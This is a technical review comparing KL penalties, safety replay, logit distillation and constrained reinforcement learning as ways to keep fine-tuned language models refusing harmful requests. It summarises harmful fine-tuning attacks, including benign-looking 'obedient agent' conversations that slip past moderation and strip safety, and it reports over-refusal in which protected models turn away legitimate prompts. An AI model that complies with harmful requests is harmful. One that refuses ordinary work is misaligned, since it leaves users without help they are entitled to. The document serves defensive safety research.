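# KL regularization, safety replay and constrained reinforcement learning compared as ways to keep a language model safe during fine-tuning

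## The three methods and the settings in which they are tested

Before release, developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests. Many customers then fine-tune the released model, training it further on their own data to improve it at one job, such as writing code or answering support questions. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Three families of methods aim to prevent this. KL regularization penalizes the fine-tuned model for drifting from the original, safety replay mixes examples of safe behaviour into the new data, and constrained reinforcement learning trains the model on the new task under an explicit limit on unsafe output.

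### How a model learns to refuse, and how it forgets

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to refuse through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make each response more probable given its prompt. For safety training, the prompts are dangerous or delicate requests, and the responses are often refusals or redirections. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. The model generates its own responses, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

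Safety training in practice has moved beyond flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which covers the deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5, describes a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for partial, safe help. Research on fine-tuning damage still mostly measures whether the model refuses or complies.

A model's safe behaviour is only a pattern of output probabilities, produced by the same weights that later training will change. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the damage fine-tuning does to this behaviour as catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an earlier skill while learning a later one. In their account, safety alignment is the first task and training on the customer's data is the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the second task alone, so the loss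 on the safety examples can rise.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. A later survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), credits it with the first demonstration. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then represented the state of the art among open and closed models. They trained both for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two common datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 to 5, and measured the share rated 5, the most harmful score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2 started from a lower share and reached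 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly, even though the training followed Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the share of harmful replies.

The effect persists in later models. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from one safety dataset, WildJailbreak, rose from 10.5% before training to 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000. However, in experiments that Huang and colleagues summarize, training at a low learning rate on film-review sentiment labels alone barely changed the harmfulness of a Llama-2 model. How much a harmless dataset reduces safety depends on the dataset and on training settings such as the learning rate.

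### What the experiments train and what they measure

Many of the experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with few entries. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses rank 16. At that rank, the two matrices added to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix have about 131,000 entries between them, compared with almost 16.8 million in the original. Freezing the original weights does not protect the model's refusals, because the added matrices change the output of every layer that has them.

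Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully according to a judge, normally another language model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compute ASR on 240 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, so one changed verdict moves the result by 0.4 percentage points. Other researchers report a "harmful score" or "harmfulness rate", which may use a different threshold. Qi and colleagues, for example, count only replies with the highest harmfulness rating.

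The second measure is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The prompts used to measure it typically look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. This rate should be read together with the attack success rate (ASR), because a method can lower ASR by making the model refuse legitimate requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Both rates also depend on the benchmark and the judge, sometimes enough to change which method scores better.

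### The three objectives

In what follows $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The model in training assigns $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from before fine-tuning. Plain supervised fine-tuning on task data $D$ minimizes the task loss

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

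**KL regularization** adds a penalty for divergence from the reference model:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and has no upper bound. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Q$ denotes the prompts on which the training code computes the penalty. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, make the obvious but consequential choice to take these prompts from the fine-tuning data.

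The KL penalty came into language-model training through RLHF, where developers subtract it from the reward to limit drift from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results by human ratings, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that a larger penalty only partly reduced the forgetting of earlier abilities. Neither result concerns refusals, but they show that the penalty has long been an imprecise way to control how a model changes in training.

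**Safety replay** adds a second supervised loss, on a set $S$ of safety examples:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In practice, the trainer often shuffles the safety examples into the task data. Fang and colleagues note that if these examples make up a fraction $r$ of the mixture, the implied weight is $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, or about 0.11 at their default of one example in ten. The set $S$ may contain only refusals, or it may also include harmless prompts with helpful answers to reduce over-refusal.

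A variant called logit distillation keeps the safety prompts but trains the model to reproduce the reference model's raw output scores (logits) on them instead of the written responses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that this matters because the reference model may itself comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Distillation preserves these faults along with the model's good behavior, whereas training on good written answers can correct them, or overcorrect.

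Safety replay is a form of KL regularization when the safety responses in $S$ are sampled from the reference model. The replay loss then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on the safety prompts plus a term that does not depend on $\theta$. This is the KL penalty with the two models in reversed order and $Q$ restricted to safety prompts. The equality no longer holds if the responses are edited, as when Fang and colleagues replace the model's own unsafe answers with refusals. Because replay uses only safety prompts, comparing it with KL regularization often also means comparing two sets of prompts.

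**Constrained reinforcement learning** has no written target responses. The model generates its own, a reward $r(x,y)$ scores how well each does the task, and a separate cost $c(x,y)$ scores how unsafe it is:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \ell .$$

The standard source for constrained reinforcement learning is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). They train the cost model on human judgements so that unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones below. They first required every response to every prompt to be safe, but reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee that, so they limited the expected cost instead. During training, a multiplier adjusts the weight of the cost according to whether the language model is breaching that limit.

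A limit on the mean cost can be met even when some responses are very unsafe. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of +10, the mean is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues therefore include a setting that tightens the limit. They designed the method to make a model safer, not to preserve safety it already had. The constraint can also be combined with a KL penalty, as in *BSO* (2026), which builds on their formulation and keeps the penalty in the reward.

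### Why the prompts under a KL penalty matter

A penalty averaged over all prompts can miss exactly the change that it is there to prevent. Take a harmful prompt that the reference model refuses with probability 0.95 and the tuned model with probability 0.60. Sorting all responses into refusals and compliances gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.95} + 0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05} \approx -0.28 + 0.83 \approx 0.56 \text{ nats}.$$

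Sorting responses into two groups cannot raise the divergence, so the divergence over individual responses would be at least this large. With the models in the opposite order, the two-group divergence is 0.33. The model now complies with this prompt eight times as often as before, and the penalty clearly reflects this increase.

Now let 1% of the prompts in $Q$ be of this kind, while the other 99% show a small drift of 0.01 nats from learning the task. The average is

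$$0.01 \times 0.56 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0155 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that kept every refusal but drifted by 0.0155 nats on every prompt would incur the same penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, restoring the lost refusals would lower the total loss by about 0.0005, so any larger gain on the task would outweigh it. The penalty would be about 36 times as large if it were computed on the harmful prompts alone.

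The penalty still pushes the model toward refusing harmful requests. If refusing them did not hurt task performance, enough training would eventually recover the refusals. But fine-tuning runs are short and use small batches. If 1% of prompts are harmful, about 85% of batches of sixteen contain none. Even 1% is a high estimate, since the share is zero when the trainer draws $Q$ from a customer's harmless data. The penalty can then protect refusals only indirectly, by limiting how far the model moves in general.

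In practice, the loss of refusal can be larger than in the example. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, measured the probability that a response opens with a refusal in five models. Harmful fine-tuning lowered it from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. By the same two-way calculation, a fall from 0.92 to 0.07 is a KL divergence of roughly 2.1 nats. If this happened on 1% of prompts, it would still raise the average only to about 0.03 nats.

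Researchers differ in which prompts they use to measure or penalize the divergence. *DataShield* (2026) examines how harmless fine-tuning affects safety. It measures the divergence only on harmful prompts and finds it minimal for models trained on examples that its method rates as low-risk. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the penalty only to harmless prompts. The aim is to change behaviour on harmful prompts while preserving ordinary helpfulness, and a penalty on the harmful prompts would hinder that change.

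Averaging also dilutes the signal within a response. The first few words often determine whether a model refuses, and a penalty spread evenly over several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) gives those words little weight. Constrained SFT, a supervised method that Huang and colleagues class with the distance penalties, restricts change most strongly on the first tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies its KL term only to tokens relevant to safety, wherever they appear in the response.

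### Benign, subtly harmful and openly harmful data

The content of the fine-tuning data determines what a method must counteract. With benign data, safety erodes as a side effect, since no training example rewards compliance with a dangerous request. Openly harmful data pair dangerous requests with compliant answers, so the task loss rewards unsafe behaviour. Qi and colleagues needed only ten such examples, at a cost of under $0.20, to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Because the data now include harmful prompts, a KL penalty on the training prompts is no longer diluted, but it conflicts directly with the task loss, and the outcome depends on $\beta$.

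Subtly harmful data fall between these categories. Each example may look safe to a filter, but the set as a whole teaches the model something harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them, but fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Later work found that training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can cause harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. Huang and colleagues discuss the insecure-code result under attacks with benign data, because code passes a content filter.

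Openly harmful training data remains a practical risk even with filters. A moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let 7.7% of harmful examples through. Experimenters therefore often mix harmful examples with ordinary task data. In a typical set-up, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* combines 4,500 task examples with 500 unsafe ones.

An early trial of safety replay across all three kinds of data shows how much the setting matters. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to each of their GPT-3.5 Turbo runs:

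| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 examples) |
| 10 obedient-agent conversations (subtly harmful) | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 examples) |
| 100 harmful answers (openly harmful) | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 examples) |

Replay improved safety in every run but never restored it to its original level. It looks weakest on the benign data, but the proportion of safety examples differs greatly between runs. The two harmful runs had one safety example for every task example, whereas Alpaca has about 52,000 entries, so 500 safety examples would be around 1% of the full set. Doubling them to 1,000 brought no further gain (22.1%). The table therefore doesn't show whether the weaker result comes from the kind of data or the amount of replay, and it includes no KL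 penalty or constrained method for comparison.

### Who controls the training loss

All three methods change the training procedure, so they work only if whoever runs the training applies them. On a commercial fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training. The customer uploads data through an interface and has no access to the weights (Stanford HAI, 2024), so a hostile customer has to attack through the data. On OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting Qi and colleagues could choose was the number of passes over the data. The provider can filter the uploaded data, and it can add a KL term or mix in safety examples whether or not the customer wants them.

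The provider also tends to have the necessary materials. Replay works best with good safety examples, and developers seldom publish the ones they used. Of the four models Fang and colleagues studied, only OLMo 2 came with its training data. Constrained reinforcement learning requires more than replay: a reward, a cost model and the computing time to generate responses throughout training. It suits services that offer reinforcement learning to customers, as OpenAI's has done since December 2024.

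None of the three methods stops someone who downloads an open model and wants it to comply with harmful requests, because that person can set $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to zero, delete the constraint and train as they please. Defences against this have to be applied before release, by making the weights harder to retrain, and Huang and colleagues survey several attempts. A well-meaning user of an open model is closer to the provider's situation, because they choose the loss and have reason to keep the model safe. Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source training software should mix in safety data by default for such users, who may not know that training on a harmless dataset can make the model less safe.

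## Safety replay and output matching across a sequence of benign tasks

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that adding 3% safety examples (a few hundred demonstrations) while fine-tuning a model such as LLaMA made it substantially safer and did little harm to its scores on standard benchmarks. But when safety replay included too many of these examples, the models also refused harmless prompts that merely resembled dangerous ones.

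Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two methods, separately and together, on models that learned three harmless tasks in a row. The methods were supervised replay, which uses written answers, and logit distillation.

### A two-by-two test

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on code generation, summarizing German texts and answering science questions, using 5,000 examples for each task. They merged each task's adapter into the model before starting the next task. During every task they shuffled in the same buffer of 500 examples from WildJailbreak, so about one training example in eleven concerned safety. The buffer paired 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers.

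The loss has a switch for each use of the buffer:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),\,Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),\,Z_r\big).$$

$X_r$ are the buffer prompts, $Y_r$ the written answers, $f_\theta$ the logits of the model being trained, and $Z_r$ the reference model's logits for the same answers before any tuning. CE is the usual supervised loss and MSE the mean squared error. Setting $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives four conditions: plain tuning, supervised replay, logit distillation, and both.

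The distillation term and the KL penalty both compare the tuned model with the reference model. KL divergence compares probabilities and gives more weight to likely tokens, while the distillation term's squared error compares raw logits and weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and tuning cuts the probability of a refusal's opening word from 0.95 to 0.60 by lowering that word's logit alone. The logit falls by about 2.54, and the squared error averaged over the vocabulary is $2.54^2/32{,}000 \approx 0.0002$. Adding 0.1 to every logit produces an error of 0.01, fifty times as large, although it changes no probabilities. The KL divergence, with the reference model first, is 0.33 nats for the first change and zero for the second. A result for logit distillation therefore need not hold for a KL penalty, even on the same prompts.

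### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

The table gives the scores after the third task, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-hard is much harder than the other over-refusal benchmark.

| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench-hard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | Plain tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
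| | Logit distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Base model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | Plain tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Logit distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, supervised replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Distillation did little more than reverse the damage from plain fine-tuning. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, as it had before fine-tuning, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose by only 5.1 points. The two methods differed in the same way with other random seeds and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B. Automated judges assigned all these scores, and no human checked the judges for errors.

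For Llama, how much over-refusal increases depends on the baseline. The base model refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard, and plain tuning cut this to 11.1% while making the model much less safe. Every protected version refuses over 60 points more of these prompts than the plainly tuned model, but at most 5 points more than the base model. XSTest separates the methods better because the base model had room to get worse on it. Replay alone raised over-refusal there from 4.8% to 24.9%, whereas distillation left it at 4.5%. A provider starting from this Llama model has good reason to prefer distillation, which ends within four points of replay on ASR. The case is far weaker for Mistral, because distillation leaves ASR at a level few providers would accept.

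The task scores do not show any of this. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four conditions, and the science and summarization scores were also close. A customer who checked only task scores would not notice that the model had started refusing legitimate requests.

Replay and distillation do not simply add up. The interaction measures how much replay's effect on ASR changes when distillation is already switched on. For Mistral it is

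$$(7.1 - 46.7) - (1.0 - 69.6) = -39.6 + 68.6 = +29.0 \text{ points}.$$

Replay lowers ASR by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation, a difference of 29.0 points. At least 21.9 of those points arise because ASR cannot fall below zero. If the separate effects of replay (−68.6) and distillation (−22.9) added up, the combination would have an ASR of −21.9%.

Distillation lowers Mistral's ASR by 22.9 points without replay but raises it by 6.1 points with replay. It holds the combined model partly to a reference model that complied with many harmful requests. The interaction on Llama is larger, at +33.6 points, but less informative, because the zero floor forces 32.2 of those points. Adding distillation to replay on Llama changes ASR by only 0.2 points. The floor does not affect over-refusal on XSTest. On Mistral, replay increases over-refusal by 25.2 points when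 used alone and by 9.4 points when combined with distillation, so distillation does restrain the excess refusals.

### Why distillation keeps the starting model's faults

Distillation starts with a loss of zero because the model in training starts as the reference model. The loss grows only as the model moves away, so it can pull the model back to where it began but no further. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the base model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the buffer contained no examples of misbehavior for distillation to copy. Mistral's faults were on prompts outside the buffer, and distillation provided no training signal to correct them.

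Supervised replay keeps training the model to refuse, even on prompts it already refuses. The refusals in the buffer come from WildJailbreak and are worded differently from the base model's own, so their loss is well above zero on those prompts too. Training keeps raising the probability of the buffer's refusals, which also makes the model more likely to refuse prompts outside the buffer, both harmful and harmless.

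An experiment by Fang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supports this explanation. The model generates its own replay data, a method designed for developers who lack the original safety data. Before fine-tuning, 3.7% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. Averaged over five benign tasks, fine-tuning without replay raised this to 6.3%. Replaying the model's unedited answers, which is roughly equivalent to a KL penalty on the safety prompts, gave 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers from the replay data gave 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.6%, well below the original model's rate. The choice of replay data hardly mattered for OLMo 2, which started at only 0.6% and so had few unsafe answers to correct. It ended between 0.50% and 0.57% with every version.

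Distillation looks much stronger in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, and the starting model is a likely reason. They took LLaMA2-7B without safety training and aligned it on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half harmless. They then fine-tuned it on one benign task at a time: GSM8K mathematics, film-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code. Their safety buffer was 5% of the size of the task data and came from the same source as the alignment data. Their distillation method, DER, has no supervised term on the written refusals, so it matches the distillation condition of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. The table shows ASR averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

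| Method | What it tries to preserve | ASR after GSM8K | ASR after SST2 | ASR after code | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| DER | Logits on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh | Written refusals, with an unlearning step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
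| LwF | Internal states on the task prompts | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| EWC | Weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Large weight changes from both training stages, by merging | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

The row for LwF (learning without forgetting) is relevant to KL regularization because the method uses no safety prompts. It penalizes the squared difference between the two models' last hidden states, the vectors from which they compute their logits, on the customer's own task data. ASR stayed below 5%, even though a penalty averaged over harmless prompts should protect refusals only weakly. Limiting how far the model moves in general can evidently be enough to keep it safe on benign data, though LwF also learned the least mathematics. EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which penalizes changes to the weights themselves, was much less reliable.

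Alssum and colleagues report exactly the same three ASR values for LwF on clean data as on data that were one-tenth harmful, so one set may be a copying error. A separate table gives 2.8% for the clean GSM8K run, so the conclusion for that task still holds. When 20% of the data were harmful, LwF's ASR on GSM8K jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation on safety examples.

Their over-refusal results appear to come from the runs with 10% harmful data, since the accompanying ASR figures match those runs. After GSM8K, the distilled model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for the plainly tuned model. The comparison omits the aligned model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the distilled model inherited its refusals from that model, as Llama did in the sequential experiment, or acquired them during training.

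### Keeping the refusal direction did not keep the model safe

If distillation preserves a model's outputs, it might also preserve the internal mechanism of refusal, and a provider could then check that mechanism instead of testing behaviour. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in each of 13 open models depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it caused refusals.

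Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this direction before and after tuning. They averaged the activations at one layer over 112 harmful prompts and over 112 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They compared the direction in each tuned model with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Mistral-7B | Similarity to the base direction | HarmBench ASR |
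|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% |

Plain tuning and replay turned the direction by almost the same amount, but the resulting models had the highest and lowest ASR, respectively. Cosine similarity measures how much the representation changed, not whether the change made the model more or less willing to comply. Closeness to the base direction mainly indicates that a model was trained with distillation. Fidelity to the base model also cannot indicate safety when the base model is unsafe.

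A second test examined whether each tuned model's refusals still depended on its own direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado subtracted the component along that direction from every activation and counted how many refusals of 60 new harmful prompts disappeared. For Llama, 69% disappeared in the base model, 71% after distillation and only 6% after supervised replay, although the replay model had refused nearly every harmful prompt before the subtraction. Replay therefore left Llama with refusals that this one direction at this layer does not explain. They might depend on several directions or on a direction at another layer, and the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. The difference was smaller on Mistral, where subtracting the component removed 19% of refusals after replay and 32% after distillation.

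### What goes into the replay data

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer affects the trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal. For two task orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method with equal numbers of each, keeping the total at 500. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. Over-refusal was still several times the base model's 13.0% in both orders.

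Replaying poor safety data can make a model less safe than using no replay. Fang and colleagues compared several replay sources at one example in ten, including BeaverTails, a public safety dataset from which they had removed every response labelled unsafe. Mixing it into training raised the average harmful score from 6.3% with no replay to 31.6% on Llama-3, and from 16.4% to 42.2% on Qwen2.5. They attribute this to noisy examples that the labels fail to catch. Another public dataset, Aegis, made three of the four models safer but OLMo 2 less safe.

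Their alternative, GR-SAP, uses the model itself to generate the replay data. The prompt states that the model once refused a request in a given area, such as cybercrime, and instructs it to repeat that request. The first few words of the reply are already filled in, and the model continues them with a request it makes up. The procedure produces 512 candidates in each of 38 areas and discards near-duplicates, irrelevant requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable. The model then answers the remaining requests. If a separate classifier, WildGuard, labels an answer unsafe, the model receives the request again with an instruction to refuse it, and the refusal replaces the answer. For one model, this takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 processor.

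Across the five tasks, this data reduced the average harmful score on every model:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned without replay | Tuned with GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

For OLMo 2, the generated data could be compared with the developer's own safety data, which gave 0.60%. Generated data can thus replace the original safety data when it is unavailable, at least for a model that was already very safe. Task accuracy usually changed by less than one point, but Mistral lost about nine points on WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution test, with large variation between runs.

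Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, though their method gives reason to expect some. For example, they cite Llama-3's offer to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as a safety failure. Replacing that answer with a refusal lowers the harmful score, but it also teaches the model to refuse a novelist's request. The omission is important because the largest improvements came from such replacement refusals.

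More replay sometimes made the model less safe. When the replay share increased from 10% to 30% of the GSM8K mixture, Llama-3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise and blur the model's safety boundaries. A shortage of corrected refusals could also contribute. They use equal numbers of corrected refusals and ordinary answers until the corrected refusals run out, and fewer than one in ten generated answers needs correcting. A larger replay set may therefore contain a smaller share of corrected refusals, the examples that matter most.

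### How damage builds up over several tasks

An organization may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the effect of each task then depends on those before it. When science questions came first, they raised Llama's ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but in the two orders that ended with them, the final ASR averaged 47.7%. Across all six orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found final ASRs between 19.6% and 52.1% for plainly tuned Llama and between 57.9% and 76.2% for Mistral. Damage did not always accumulate. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, code, though it never returned to its original level.

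The main comparison averages results over three task orders, two of which end with science questions, and this makes plain tuning look slightly worse than it is. With plain tuning, Llama's mean ASR is 38.3% over those three orders and 33.5% over all six. Combining replay with distillation made the results much less sensitive to order, with final ASR ranging from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama.

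Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a less favourable result for replay in *SafeAnchor*, where it slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, with 5,000 examples per domain. They measured safety with a composite score of refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness and lack of social bias, where higher is better. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 under plain LoRA training and to 64.8 when they mixed 10% safety data into each domain. After training on two further domains, the model with replay had dropped to 50.9.

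This seems to contradict the ASR of 1.0% that replay achieved on Mistral with a similar share of safety examples. The difference may come from the safety data, since Guo and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, which made most models worse in Fang and colleagues' experiments. It may also come from the composite measure. Refusals account for at most 33.3 points of the composite, so the 47.8-point fall under plain training must include sizeable losses of truthfulness or increases in bias, which examples of refusal would not obviously prevent.

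SafeAnchor itself combines three protections and ended at 85.2 after three domains. It relies mainly on gradient projection. Before training, it collects the gradients that would change the model's answers to 500 safety examples and identifies the few directions in which they vary most, about eight per layer. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $g$ is the gradient from the task data, the projected gradient is

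$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g .$$

The update then has no component along the safety directions. To avoid blocking too much learning, SafeAnchor relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. It also adds a KL penalty on the safety prompts and runs a short round of replay whenever the refusal rate drops more than 5% below its starting value.

Guo and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Strict projection raised the composite score from 44.2 to 79.6, and relaxing the projection raised it to 82.4. Adding the KL penalty gained another 1.3 points, and adding triggered replay gained 1.5 more. KL and replay were added last, when little damage remained to prevent, so their small gains don't show that they are weak. Putting the reference model first in the KL divergence scored 1.8 points higher than the standard penalty, which puts the tuned model first.

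The choice of reference may explain some of the remaining damage. SafeAnchor compares the model with its state after the previous domain, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always distilled from the original model. When the reference is updated after each domain, safety lost in one domain is also missing from the target for the next. SafeAnchor's score did fall by about two points per domain, to 81.6 after five. Guo and colleagues did not test whether projection avoids over-refusal, the main drawback of replay.

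SafeLoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) instead applies a projection after training, and its effect on over-refusal has been measured. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the unaligned model's weights from the safety-trained model's to get $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, then forms $P = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$. It replaces a fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with its projection $P\,\Delta W$ if the cosine similarity between the two is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

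Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their plainly tuned models with $\tau = 0.5$. Llama's ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the base model's 5.8%, while its refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate Mistral run, raising $\tau$ to 1.0, which projects every update, lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%. That is close to the base model's 52.1%, but ASR would also return to that level if the projection had erased most of the update, and they did not check how well the projected models performed their tasks. They projected only after all training had finished, so each adapter was trained on top of unprojected ones. SafeLoRA's results were similarly uneven in Alssum and colleagues' runs with 10% harmful data, where it reduced ASR from 76.7% to 24.4% on GSM8K but only from 78.3% to 72.4% on SST2.

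## KL regularization compared with five other training objectives

A KL penalty can behave differently from logit distillation even on the same prompts, so it needs to be tested separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues (January 2026) did this by fine-tuning models on harmless tasks under six training objectives, with the LoRA settings fixed, and measuring safety as the amount of training grew. Earlier work such as *Accidental Vulnerability* had looked for causes of lost safety in the fine-tuning data, for example its toxicity or linguistic features.

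Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of training objective has little effect on safety in short runs but a large effect in longer ones. They call KL regularization and another objective, ORPO, the most protective. Their evidence supports this for KL regularization on a personality test but not on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

### The six objectives

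Plain supervised fine-tuning is the baseline, and KL regularization uses a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001. The other four objectives change either the training data or how the model learns from it.

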